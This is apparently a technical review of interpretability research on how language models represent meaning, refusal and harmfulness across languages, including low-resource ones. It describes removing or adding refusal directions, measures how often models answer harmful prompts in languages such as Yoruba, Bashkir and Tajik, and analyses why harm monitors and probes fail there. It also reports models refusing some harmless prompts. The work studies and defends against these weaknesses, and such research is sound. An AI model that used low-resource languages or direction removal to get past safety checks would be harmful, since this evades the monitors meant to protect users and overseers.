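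Copying before layer 12 had no effect, and the model answered with the Chinese word for "lemon". Copying between layer 12 and about layer 16 made it answer "limone", Italian for "lemon". Copying after that made it answer "libro", Italian for "book". The output language therefore reached the last token a few layers before the concept did.

This result doesn't settle whether the model has one concept of a book or a separate one for each language. Suppose the activation for concept $C$ in language $L$ is a sum, $z_C + z_L$. Averaging over $k$ languages then leaves the concept intact:

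$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{L_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{L_i}.$$

Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for a word over prompts that gave it in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The model was more likely to produce the right Chinese word than when the activations came from a single language pair. Averaging several prompts in the same language pair did not help, so the benefit came from mixing languages. If concept and language were entangled, mixing languages should have made the right word harder to recover. The finding held in several other models.

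This is strong evidence that models share concepts across languages, but the concepts tested were things like books and lemons. The harmfulness of a request depends on how its words combine and what the user wants to do, and it may be harder to separate from language.

### Shared features and language-specific features

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into parts without being told what to look for. It is a small network that expands an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

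$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network is trained to make $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping few of the $f_i$ above zero. Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and $f_i$ measures how active it is. After training, researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. Some features respond to safety-relevant content such as harmful requests.

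In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's interpretability researchers used a related tool on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential features in every prompt. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model switched to giving a synonym of "small" in all three languages. The replacement features had to be several times stronger than normal, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

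To see how general this was, the researchers collected paragraphs on many topics, along with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If two versions each activated 100 features and had 60 in common, the overlap would be 60/140, or 43%. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, and the difference was largest in the middle layers and small in the first and last ones. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high as in a smaller model. The early experiments on small open models may therefore understate sharing in larger ones.

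Overlap also depends on the amount of text. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) compared English paragraphs with their French translations and found more overlap in the last sentence than in the first. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite trend, so the increase probably reflects a fuller representation of the meaning. If representations of harm follow the same pattern, a probe might transfer between languages less well on a one-line request than on a long one.

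Other features respond to a single language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that were much more active in one of ten languages than in the other nine. For most languages, one feature stood out. Removing a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had far less effect on the others. The same word can also activate these features differently depending on the words before it. A French noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly after Spanish words than on its own, and the French feature less.

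*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) found 540 language-specific features among two million in a small Llama model. Most were in the middle to late layers, while features common to at least nine of the 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. To count as language-specific, a feature had to be active in at least 98% of a language's examples, which would exclude a feature for a Thai insult, for instance. The low count therefore doesn't mean that almost all features are shared.

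English again behaved differently in *LangFIR* (2026), which found that removing English features from Llama 3.1 8B had almost no effect in most layers, possibly because the model mixes its representation of English with general concepts. If so, it could be hard to remove everything specific to English from a direction learned from English prompts.

### Which layers settle language and content

An activation copied from one translation prompt to another carries both the sentence's content and an instruction about the output language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated the two with a control. They picked sentences that a model translated well in one direction (say, Hindi to English) and badly in another (say, Kashmiri to Chinese). They then copied the last token's activation from a successful run, on either the same sentence or a different one, into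 the failing run. If an activation from a different sentence helps just as much, it isn't helping by supplying content.

In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, activations from runs that translated into English began to switch the output to English at about layer 16. It made no measurable difference whether they came from the right sentence. Content began to matter one layer later. On a multiple-choice reading test, copying the activation from a successful run on the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Activations from other questions never did much better than chance, which was 25%. The choice between non-English languages mostly came later still. The order was the same in all three models:

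| Model | Layers | English default | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

This need not conflict with Dumas and colleagues' result, in which the output had switched to Italian before the concept arrived. In Gemma, other widely used languages in the Latin alphabet switched about as early as English did, and Italian belongs to that group. The late switches involved languages such as Hindi and Russian, or closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish.

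These layer numbers apply only to the last token, which was a fixed part of the template in Qian and Scherrer's prompts. The sentence's own tokens may carry its meaning much earlier. Many harm probes also read a fixed token at the end of the prompt, so they may work poorly at layers before the prompt's content reaches that token. They may also work poorly at the last layers, where activations increasingly reflect the choice of output words. Verma and colleagues' classifier likewise did worse at the final layer than at an earlier one.

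Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce the switch to English with sparse autoencoder features. Copying whole activations turned 76% to 97% of Gemma's outputs into English, but changing the selected features left the share at its normal 0% to 5%. For Norwegian and Swedish, features captured over 90% of the difference between the two languages' average activations, yet changing them at the last token didn't switch the language. Language features that are easy to find may therefore have little effect on the output, at least when changed at that token.

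### Word fragments and rare languages

The model first has to assemble words from tokens. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, and developers usually give most of it to languages with plenty of text, so words in other languages are split into more pieces. A tokenizer's fertility is the average number of tokens it uses per word. A fertility of 1.2 means most words are single tokens, whereas a fertility of 5 means a ten-word request takes about 50 tokens. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) cites earlier work linking high fertility to worse performance, and hypothesises that it also affects how well safety training carries over between languages.

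High fertility could weaken a probe's signal in two ways. The model may need more layers to join the fragments of each word, so the meaning may be less complete at the layer the probe reads than it would be in English. Fragments also dilute the signal when a probe averages over all tokens. If, as a simplification, only the last fragment of each word carried the word's meaning, such a probe would get a quarter as much signal from words split into four pieces as from whole words.

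There is good evidence for the delay. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained 39 models with 16 layers each on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, either one language at a time or English with one other. Every tokenizer had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, but some spread it over 419 languages and others over 20, five or two. They measured how often a sentence's activation was closer to that of its true translation than to that of any other candidate, in both directions. For English and German, this share first reached 90% at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 with the 20-, five- and two-language tokenizers. Most of the difference was in the first nine layers, and translations aligned well in the later layers whichever tokenizer was used.

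A poor tokenizer alone thus seems to delay sharing until later layers more than prevent it, and a probe in a later layer might avoid most of the damage. But all five languages had billions of tokens of training text. A language like Amharic has both high fertility and little training data, and a model trained on few examples of a word may never form a clear representation of its meaning, however many layers it has.

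Better alignment also did not make the models learn more from a second language. Von Rad and colleagues found that adding English to the training data helped with French but hurt with Arabic and Chinese, whichever tokenizer they used. They studied transfer during training rather than the reuse of a probe, but their results are a reason not to infer one form of sharing from another.

### From shared meaning to a probe's score

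The effect on a probe is easiest to see if the sum of concept and language is extended slightly. Let $m(x)$ be the shared representation of a text's meaning, $\alpha_L$ the strength with which it appears in language $L$, and $b_L$ a component that all texts in that language have in common. A probe with weights $w$ then gives the score

$$w^\top h_L(x) = \alpha_L\, w^\top m(x) + w^\top b_L.$$

If $\alpha_L$ is positive, harmful texts still score higher than harmless ones on average, which is why shared meaning allows a probe to transfer. A lower $\alpha_L$ narrows the gap between the two averages. The last term shifts every score in the language equally, so the threshold set for English no longer fits. For example, if harmful English texts average 4 and harmless ones 0, an $\alpha_L$ of 0.75 and a shift of −1.5 change the averages to 1.5 and −1.5. At those averages, the hypothetical monitor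 described earlier missed four in five harmful prompts.

Training a probe only on English examples does not make it insensitive to $b_L$, because a weight that responds to Swahili does not raise the training loss. Including harmful and harmless examples in several languages would penalise such weights.

The standard measures of sharing can't rule these problems out. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so halving an activation doesn't change the similarity, but it halves the part of the score that depends on the activation. Picking out a sentence's translation from a set of sentences tests only whether the translation is closer than the others. Matching the topic may be enough to pass that test, and a request to build a bomb has the same topic as a question about how police defuse one. A model could match nearly every sentence with its translation and still represent the difference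 between that request and that question weakly in one of the languages.

Fixing the two problems also requires different data. An operator can estimate the shift from ordinary harmless text in the new language, which is easy to collect. Measuring $\alpha_L$ also requires harmful examples, preferably with closely matched harmless ones, and many low-resource languages have few such examples.

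## The refusal direction in other languages

Models represent concepts such as "book" and "lemon" in much the same way across languages, and several research teams have tested whether the same is true of the tendency to refuse. They build on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

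### Why removal and addition are a causal test

Like the harmfulness direction, a refusal direction starts as a difference of means, usually taken at the fixed tokens that follow the request. This gives one candidate for each layer and token position, and researchers keep the one whose removal reduces refusals most.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, measured that reduction from the first token of the reply. (They are a different team from the one behind *False Sense of Security*.) If $P_R$ is the total probability of the tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry" in English, then

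$$\text{refusal score} = \ln\frac{P_R}{1-P_R}.$$

A model with a 90% chance of opening with a refusal scores 2.2, and one with a 10% chance scores −2.2. The researchers chose separate opening tokens for each language.

A probe can succeed by picking up punctuation, but erasing a direction that only tracks punctuation shouldn't stop a model from refusing. If removing a direction stops refusals, the model was probably using it. Adding the direction tests whether it is enough to cause refusals.

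The main alternative explanation is that removing the refusal direction damages the model. One check is to remove a random direction instead, which should leave refusals in place. Wang and colleagues also rejected candidate directions whose removal changed the model's first-token probabilities too much.

To test transfer, researchers take the direction from one language and intervene while the model answers prompts in another.

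### Fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues built a prompt set, PolyRefuse, by machine-translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They extracted most refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in one language, then tested them on 572 other harmful prompts per language. They translated the replies back into English and used a separate model, WildGuard, to classify whether each was a refusal.

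Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language and model tested. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. In three models, removing any of these directions raised compliance to around 90% or more in all the "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the models normally refuse reliably.

Adding the English refusal direction reduced Gemma 2 9B's compliance with harmful prompts to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions taken from Yoruba also transferred poorly to other languages, though somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models do.

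The researchers attribute the transfer to the refusal directions from different languages being nearly parallel around the layers where they worked best. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) reports a cosine similarity between the English and Arabic directions of 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.81 in Qwen3 8B, but only 0.52 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

If the direction is shared, why do models still answer more harmful requests in some languages? Wang and colleagues' explanation is that harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English, so the refusal signal is weaker. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance to prompts in its own group and $b$ its average distance to prompts in the other group. The prompt's score is

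$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all prompts. It approaches 1 for tight groups that lie far apart and is near 0 for groups that overlap. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Language | Harmful prompts answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 |
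| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 |

Harmful and harmless prompts are most clearly separated in English and second most clearly in Yoruba, yet the model answers most harmful prompts in Yoruba and very few in German. Poor separation therefore can't fully explain why the model refuses less in some languages. All Yoruba prompts, harmful and harmless alike, may be shifted away from the region where the model refuses. The silhouette score wouldn't reflect such a shift, because it depends only on distances between prompts in the same language.

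In each of six languages, Wang and colleagues averaged a model's activations over the harmful prompts it answered and subtracted the average over those it refused. Adding this difference to the activations of refused prompts made the models answer 20% to 100% of them, depending on the model and language. Subtracting it from the activations of answered prompts left at most 25% still answered. So the models could refuse in these languages, but whether they refused a given prompt depended on whether its activation reached the region associated with refusal.

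### Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B. Without intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

These baselines make the results hard to compare. Removing a refusal direction can raise compliance by 95 percentage points in English but by only 8 in Tajik. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was left for an increase:

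$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}.$$

A value of 1 means removal eliminated every remaining refusal, and 0 means it changed nothing. The table gives compliance after removal, with $\Delta$ in brackets.

| Direction from | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
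| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.26) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The Bashkir direction looks effective on Bashkir prompts if one sees only the 72% compliance after removal. But compliance was 88% before, so

$$\Delta = \frac{0.72-0.88}{1-0.88} = \frac{-0.16}{0.12} \approx -1.3.$$

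Removing the supposed refusal direction made the model refuse more often, 28% of the time instead of 12%. The size of the score is misleading, though, because the measure can't exceed 1 but has no comparable lower limit when baseline compliance is high. The same 16-point fall in compliance from Belarusian's baseline would give a score of only −0.2.

Scores with small denominators are also noisier. The Belarusian direction's score of 0.13 on Bashkir prompts comes from a rise in compliance of less than two percentage points, and the 95% interval for compliance after removal, 86.9% to 92.1%, includes the baseline.

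The Tajik refusal direction transfers to other languages, though much more weakly than the English one. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% on Belarusian prompts, far more than sampling error could explain, and from 5% to 33% on English prompts. Ivanova concludes that directions from the two strongly misaligned languages, Bashkir and Tajik, don't reliably change refusal in any language, which is a stronger claim than the table supports.

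The English direction works on Bashkir prompts, but the Bashkir direction has almost no effect on English ones. This suggests that the model uses much the same refusal mechanism in both languages, but that the mechanism is hard to find using Bashkir prompts. Since the model rarely refuses in Bashkir, the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts probably reflects mostly things other than refusal. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer used for extraction, and the two were most similar several layers later.

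Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. So the direction has considerable influence even in languages where the model seldom refuses on its own, but it removes a smaller share of compliance there than in Belarusian, where the model already refused more often.

Ivanova's silhouette scores fit the poor-separation explanation better than the original Llama results do. The scores were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. Compliance rises as the score falls, except between Tajik and Bashkir, whose scores are close.

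All of these results come from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova, who isn't a native speaker of the three languages, checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones. Translation can make a harmful request harmless or meaningless, and then failing to refuse it isn't a safety failure. Translation into Yoruba has the same problem. When Wang and colleagues translated Yoruba prompts back into English, their average similarity to the originals was 72 out of 100, compared with 82 to 91 for the other languages they checked.

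High compliance rates may also include replies that don't address the request, because Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance. Such replies were common in Bin Safi's results for harmful requests in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Averaged over ten models, 25% of replies were refusals, only 5% addressed the request, and most of the rest were about something else.

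### Where transfer is uneven

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also found that the refusal direction transfers both ways between English and Chinese in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. This makes it less likely that the transfer depends on left-to-right generation.

Bin Safi tested English, Arabic and Hindi, with a random direction as a control. The table gives the share of refusals that disappeared in two of the models:

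| Prompts | Direction removed | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 90% | 26% |
| English | Arabic | 84% | 71% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 87% | 78% |
| Arabic | English | 92% | 43% |
| Hindi | Hindi | 29% | 86% |
| Hindi | English | 38% | 33% |

Removing a random direction had no effect in any of these cases, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop in refusals. But transfer was far from perfect. In Gemma, removing the Arabic direction prevented many more English refusals than removing the English direction did, even though the two were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.97.

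A refusal direction can transfer less well across spellings than across languages. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, removing the Arabic direction eliminated 51% of English refusals, but removing the English direction eliminated none of 46 refusals of English requests written in Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits. The model engaged with most of these requests, so it must have produced the refusals in some way that the English direction doesn't capture.

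Resource level matters too. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, compared harmful and harmless prompts in 18 languages and fitted up to five refusal directions in each of three models. They measured a margin, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along a direction. For the main direction it shrank outside English in every model:

| Model | English margin | Average margin in other languages |
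|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

The margin was close to zero in the lowest-resource group, which includes Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní. The other four directions had margins near or below zero outside English.

The fitting procedure also rewarded large margins in the other languages, so this isn't a pure test of an English direction. This makes the positive average less impressive but the near-zero margins more informative, because the direction barely separated prompts even in languages it was partly fitted for.

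*Decided Upstream, Written Late* gives evidence that a direction can track refusals without controlling them. In tests on Indian languages, a refusal direction read at the output position tracked refusals well, but adding it changed the outcome in at most one of five cases. Adding an upstream harmfulness direction restored refusal for 65% of the harmful requests the model had answered, and made it refuse only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size restored refusal for about 13% of the harmful requests.

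### Safety features that also carry language

A single direction can be a mixture of more specific features. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders to look for such mixtures in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In each of eight languages, they picked the five features at each layer that best predicted a harmful reply, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language.

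For each safety feature, they then found the language feature with the most similar direction and averaged the cosine similarities. In the late layers, where the safety features were most predictive, the average for harm features was about 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.1 in Gemma. Features with different labels can thus push activations in partly the same direction.

Interventions showed the practical effect. The researchers switched off the five harm features in Hindi at the layer where they were most predictive:

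| Model | Cosine with language features | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Fully fluent replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.518 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 0.541 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma | 0.041 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95.4% |

Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their replies in Hindi, while Gemma's replies stayed in Hindi. Part of the apparent safety gain may come from damage to the models, since the judges were told to count incoherent replies as harmless.

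Suppressing Qwen's Vietnamese harmless features and replacing its Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones reduced the share of lines it wrote in Vietnamese by 61 percentage points, compared with 5 in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama. When the researchers instead chose features nearly perpendicular to the language features, Qwen kept writing in Vietnamese, but the number of harmful replies fell by 12% instead of 20%. This is good evidence that Qwen switched languages because the original features were mixed with language identity.

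English features had the least in common with those of other languages in the late layers. This is compatible with the wide transfer of the English refusal direction, because five features are a small sample of what an activation contains, and different sets of features can add up to similar directions. A monitor built from a handful of English features could therefore transfer worse than one built from a whole direction.

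A small experiment posted on an online forum found this kind of instability in individual features. It used 200 entries from a public jailbreak benchmark, each with a plain and a jailbreak version, in English, Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. In Gemma 2 2B, dozens of features that predicted refusal in English did so more weakly or not at all in the other languages. For several, the association with refusal changed sign, including one whose higher activation went with refusal in English but with non-refusal in Japanese.

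Some of the weakening is expected from how the features were selected. If a researcher tests thousands of features and keeps the significant ones, some will have passed by luck and will look weaker on any new data, even in English. The strong reversal in Japanese is harder to explain that way, but a reader of the post pointed out another problem. Replies were only 30 tokens long, so a Japanese reply that opens with polite phrases might be cut off before the refusal. The result is a reason to check each feature in each language, but not strong evidence that refusal features generally reverse.

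### Why control can survive when detection doesn't

Most of these experiments test control, the last of the four senses of survival. The English refusal direction controls refusal in many languages, though less completely in Bashkir and Tajik. The model rarely refuses in some languages, and most directions taken from those languages control refusal poorly.

Control says little about the other senses, for a simple mathematical reason. If $v$ is a refusal direction one unit long, a prompt's score along it is $v^\top h$. After removal, the score is

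$$v^\top(h - vv^\top h) = v^\top h - v^\top h = 0,$$

whatever it was before. After addition, it is $v^\top h + \lambda$, so every prompt moves by the same amount. Both interventions can work perfectly in a language where harmful and harmless prompts have the same average score. A monitor in that language would be useless.

The evidence on ranking comes mainly from Ifebi and colleagues' margins. On average, harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones in the better-resourced languages, but only barely higher in the lowest-resource group. The forum experiment suggests that ranking by a single feature is even less reliable.

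The evidence partly supports refitting a probe for each language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found predictive features in all eight languages when they selected them separately for each one, but none of the eight was as poorly resourced as Yoruba or Bashkir. The silhouette scores show some separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which suggests that a refitted probe might work but isn't a test of one.

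None of the experiments applied a monitor with a threshold set in English. The closest substitute is the model's own behaviour. Ifebi and colleagues describe the model as refusing when the score along the refusal direction passes a fixed value. If so, the high compliance in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik means that many harmful prompts in those languages score below a value that works in English. A monitor using the same direction and value would miss the same requests that the model answers. The harm in those requests might still be detectable along another direction.

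## Harm, deception and hallucination signals in low-resource languages

Chat models answer many harmful requests in rare languages that they would refuse in English, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about why. One explanation is a calibration failure, in which the model detects the harm but its internal score stays below the level that triggers a refusal. The other is a representation failure, in which the model doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones well enough in those languages. The difference matters for monitoring because resetting a threshold can repair a calibration failure but can't separate groups of requests that overlap.

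### Refusal falls while harmful prompts still score higher

In June 2026, Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and measured how often three models refused its harmful prompts:

| Model | High-resource languages | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
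| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

In the low-resource languages, the models refused about 10% of harmless prompts, so on average they still treated harmful and harmless prompts differently. In some cases the difference was small. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, and in Amharic it refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones (5.4% against 4.4%).

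The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was told to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so, as in Ivanova's study, a non-refusal could still be useless. The measured refusal rate also depends on the judge. Llama refused 50.5% of harmful Korean prompts according to GPT-4o-mini, but about 96% according to a guard model called PolyGuard. PolyGuard doesn't cover the six low-resource languages. A third judge, which covers four of them, changed each model's average there by less than four percentage points, so the large drop in the last column is probably real.

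To test whether the models still represented the harm, Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from prompts in ten high-resource languages. They measured it at the last prompt token, in the layer where removing it reduced refusals most (layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama). The same direction ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases, including several where the model rarely refused. A complete lack of information about harm therefore can't explain the missing refusals.

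Harmful prompts in low-resource languages did score lower on average than those in high-resource languages. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, but it had to be added more strongly for the rarer languages. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the model represents the harm but fails to act on it.

The lower scores alone don't show whether the gap between harmful and harmless prompts narrowed or both groups shifted. Both changes probably occurred, since Aziz and colleagues describe the fall as clearest for the harmful prompts, and Ifebi and colleagues measured a much narrower gap outside English.

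### What a few examples can repair

If calibration is the main problem, a handful of labelled examples in the new language should fix a monitor. Aziz and colleagues tested this by choosing a new threshold for each low-resource language from a few harmful and harmless prompts. They scored the result with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall $R$ (the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags):

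$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

One or two examples of each kind often improved the score, especially for Qwen and Llama. Keeping the old direction and moving its threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction from the same few examples. A classifier that used ten directions from the high-resource languages had an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.78 for one that used a single direction.

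These scores are less impressive than they look, because the test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. A monitor that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.53, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.70. Llama's ten-direction classifier averaged 0.72 across all numbers of examples. It reached 0.80 with examples from the language it was tested on, but averaged 0.63 with examples from a different low-resource language, which is worse than flagging everything. Gemma's classifier scored 0.91 in both cases, while Qwen's scored 0.84 with examples from the same language and 0.79 with examples from a different one. An operator might therefore be able to calibrate Gemma's classifier on one low-resource language and use it on others, but not Llama's.

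Aziz and colleagues also used the classifier to change the models' behaviour. They added the harmfulness direction when the classifier flagged a prompt and removed that direction otherwise. With 32 examples of each kind per language, average refusal of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Without examples from those languages, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama less selective than with no intervention.

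The harmful prompts that the models still answered are the most direct evidence on the dispute. If the classifier had flagged a prompt and the model answered anyway, recognition wasn't the obstacle. The classifier had flagged 68% of these prompts in Qwen, 50% in Llama and only 6% in Gemma. In Amharic, Qwen's classifier flagged 83.6% of all harmful prompts, yet the model answered 52% of all harmful prompts despite the added direction. "Action failure" therefore fits Qwen well, whereas in Gemma the classifier had missed nearly all the harmful prompts that the model still answered.

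The classifiers also worked on harmful prompts from other sources, including MultiJail, which native speakers translated. On MultiJail, Gemma's best balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts) was 0.93. But MultiJail has no harmless prompts, so Aziz and colleagues used those from PolyRefuse, which are translated Alpaca instructions. Every test in the study thus compared harmful requests with plainly innocent ones, which a probe can often tell apart by wording or topic.

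### The reply with harder negatives

Paras Balani and Subhrakanta Panda made this objection in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They fitted logistic probes on English activations and applied them to nine other languages, once with easy negatives (AdvBench against Alpaca) and once with hard ones (the unsafe and safe prompts in XSTest). These are the AUROCs for seven of the ten languages:

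| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya Expanse, easy | Aya Expanse, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

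The easy test reproduces the good transfer that Aziz and colleagues found. On the hard test, the probes still work in French but perform much worse in Telugu and Swahili. In Amharic on Qwen, the 95% interval runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may do no better than chance.

Losses of this size are far beyond what a new threshold can repair. If scores followed two normal curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.991 would allow a monitor to catch about 85% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. With an AUROC of 0.786 it could catch about 11%, even with the best possible threshold. (This counts false alarms on look-alike prompts, which are rarer in ordinary traffic.)

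Balani and Panda conclude that the representation itself degrades, and that Aziz and colleagues had calibrated a weak remnant of it. But the comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones, from AdvBench's instructions to XSTest's questions. The models may understand XSTest's harmful questions less well in Swahili, regardless of which harmless prompts the probe has to distinguish them from. Testing AdvBench's harmful prompts against XSTest's safe ones would help to separate the effects of the two changes.

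The easy and hard tests also used different layers, because Balani and Panda chose whichever layer worked best in English. On Qwen, this was layer 13 of 28 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. Late layers have more to do with choosing output words, so a probe there might transfer poorly for reasons unrelated to harm. The Aya results make this explanation less likely, since its hard test used layer 20 of 32, much nearer the middle, and the losses were about as large. Aya's easy test worked best at layer 3, where the model has done little to combine words into meaning. This supports the suspicion that probes can do well on easy negatives by detecting wording.

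### What XSTest contains and what translation does to it

Balani and Panda almost certainly used the right prompts in their hard test but described the 200 harmful ones wrongly. They call these safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones, which would mean the probe was separating safe prompts from other safe prompts. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types, and then edited them as little as possible to make 200 clearly unsafe ones. These numbers match the two groups in the hard test.

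A more serious problem is that XSTest was written for English. Two of its ten prompt types rely on words with a double meaning or on figures of speech, as in "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?" A literal translation could turn this into a question about blowing someone up. A probe would be right to flag that question, but it would still be labelled "safe", so the AUROC would fall. A freer translation might drop the alarming word, which would make a hard negative easy and raise the AUROC.

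A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. The AUROC is an average over pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. Suppose translation makes a share $q$ of the safe prompts indistinguishable from harmful ones, while the probe ranks the rest with an AUROC of 0.99. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.99(1-q) + 0.5q.$$

If this happened to all 50 prompts of those two types, $q$ would be 0.2 and the AUROC would be 0.89. Translation would have to ruin about 42% of the safe prompts to produce the Swahili result, and about 88% to produce the Amharic one. Lost wordplay alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but generally poor translation could still account for a good part of it.

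Machine translators sometimes erase the contrast that a test depends on. Wang and Hu (2026), in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, took short English statements, reversed each one by adding or removing a "not", and translated both versions separately. Three translation models gave the same Swahili text for both versions in 63, 113 and 67 of 710 pairs, but in Spanish this happened at most five times. A standard tool for comparing meaning across languages accepted both translations in 78 of the 113 cases.

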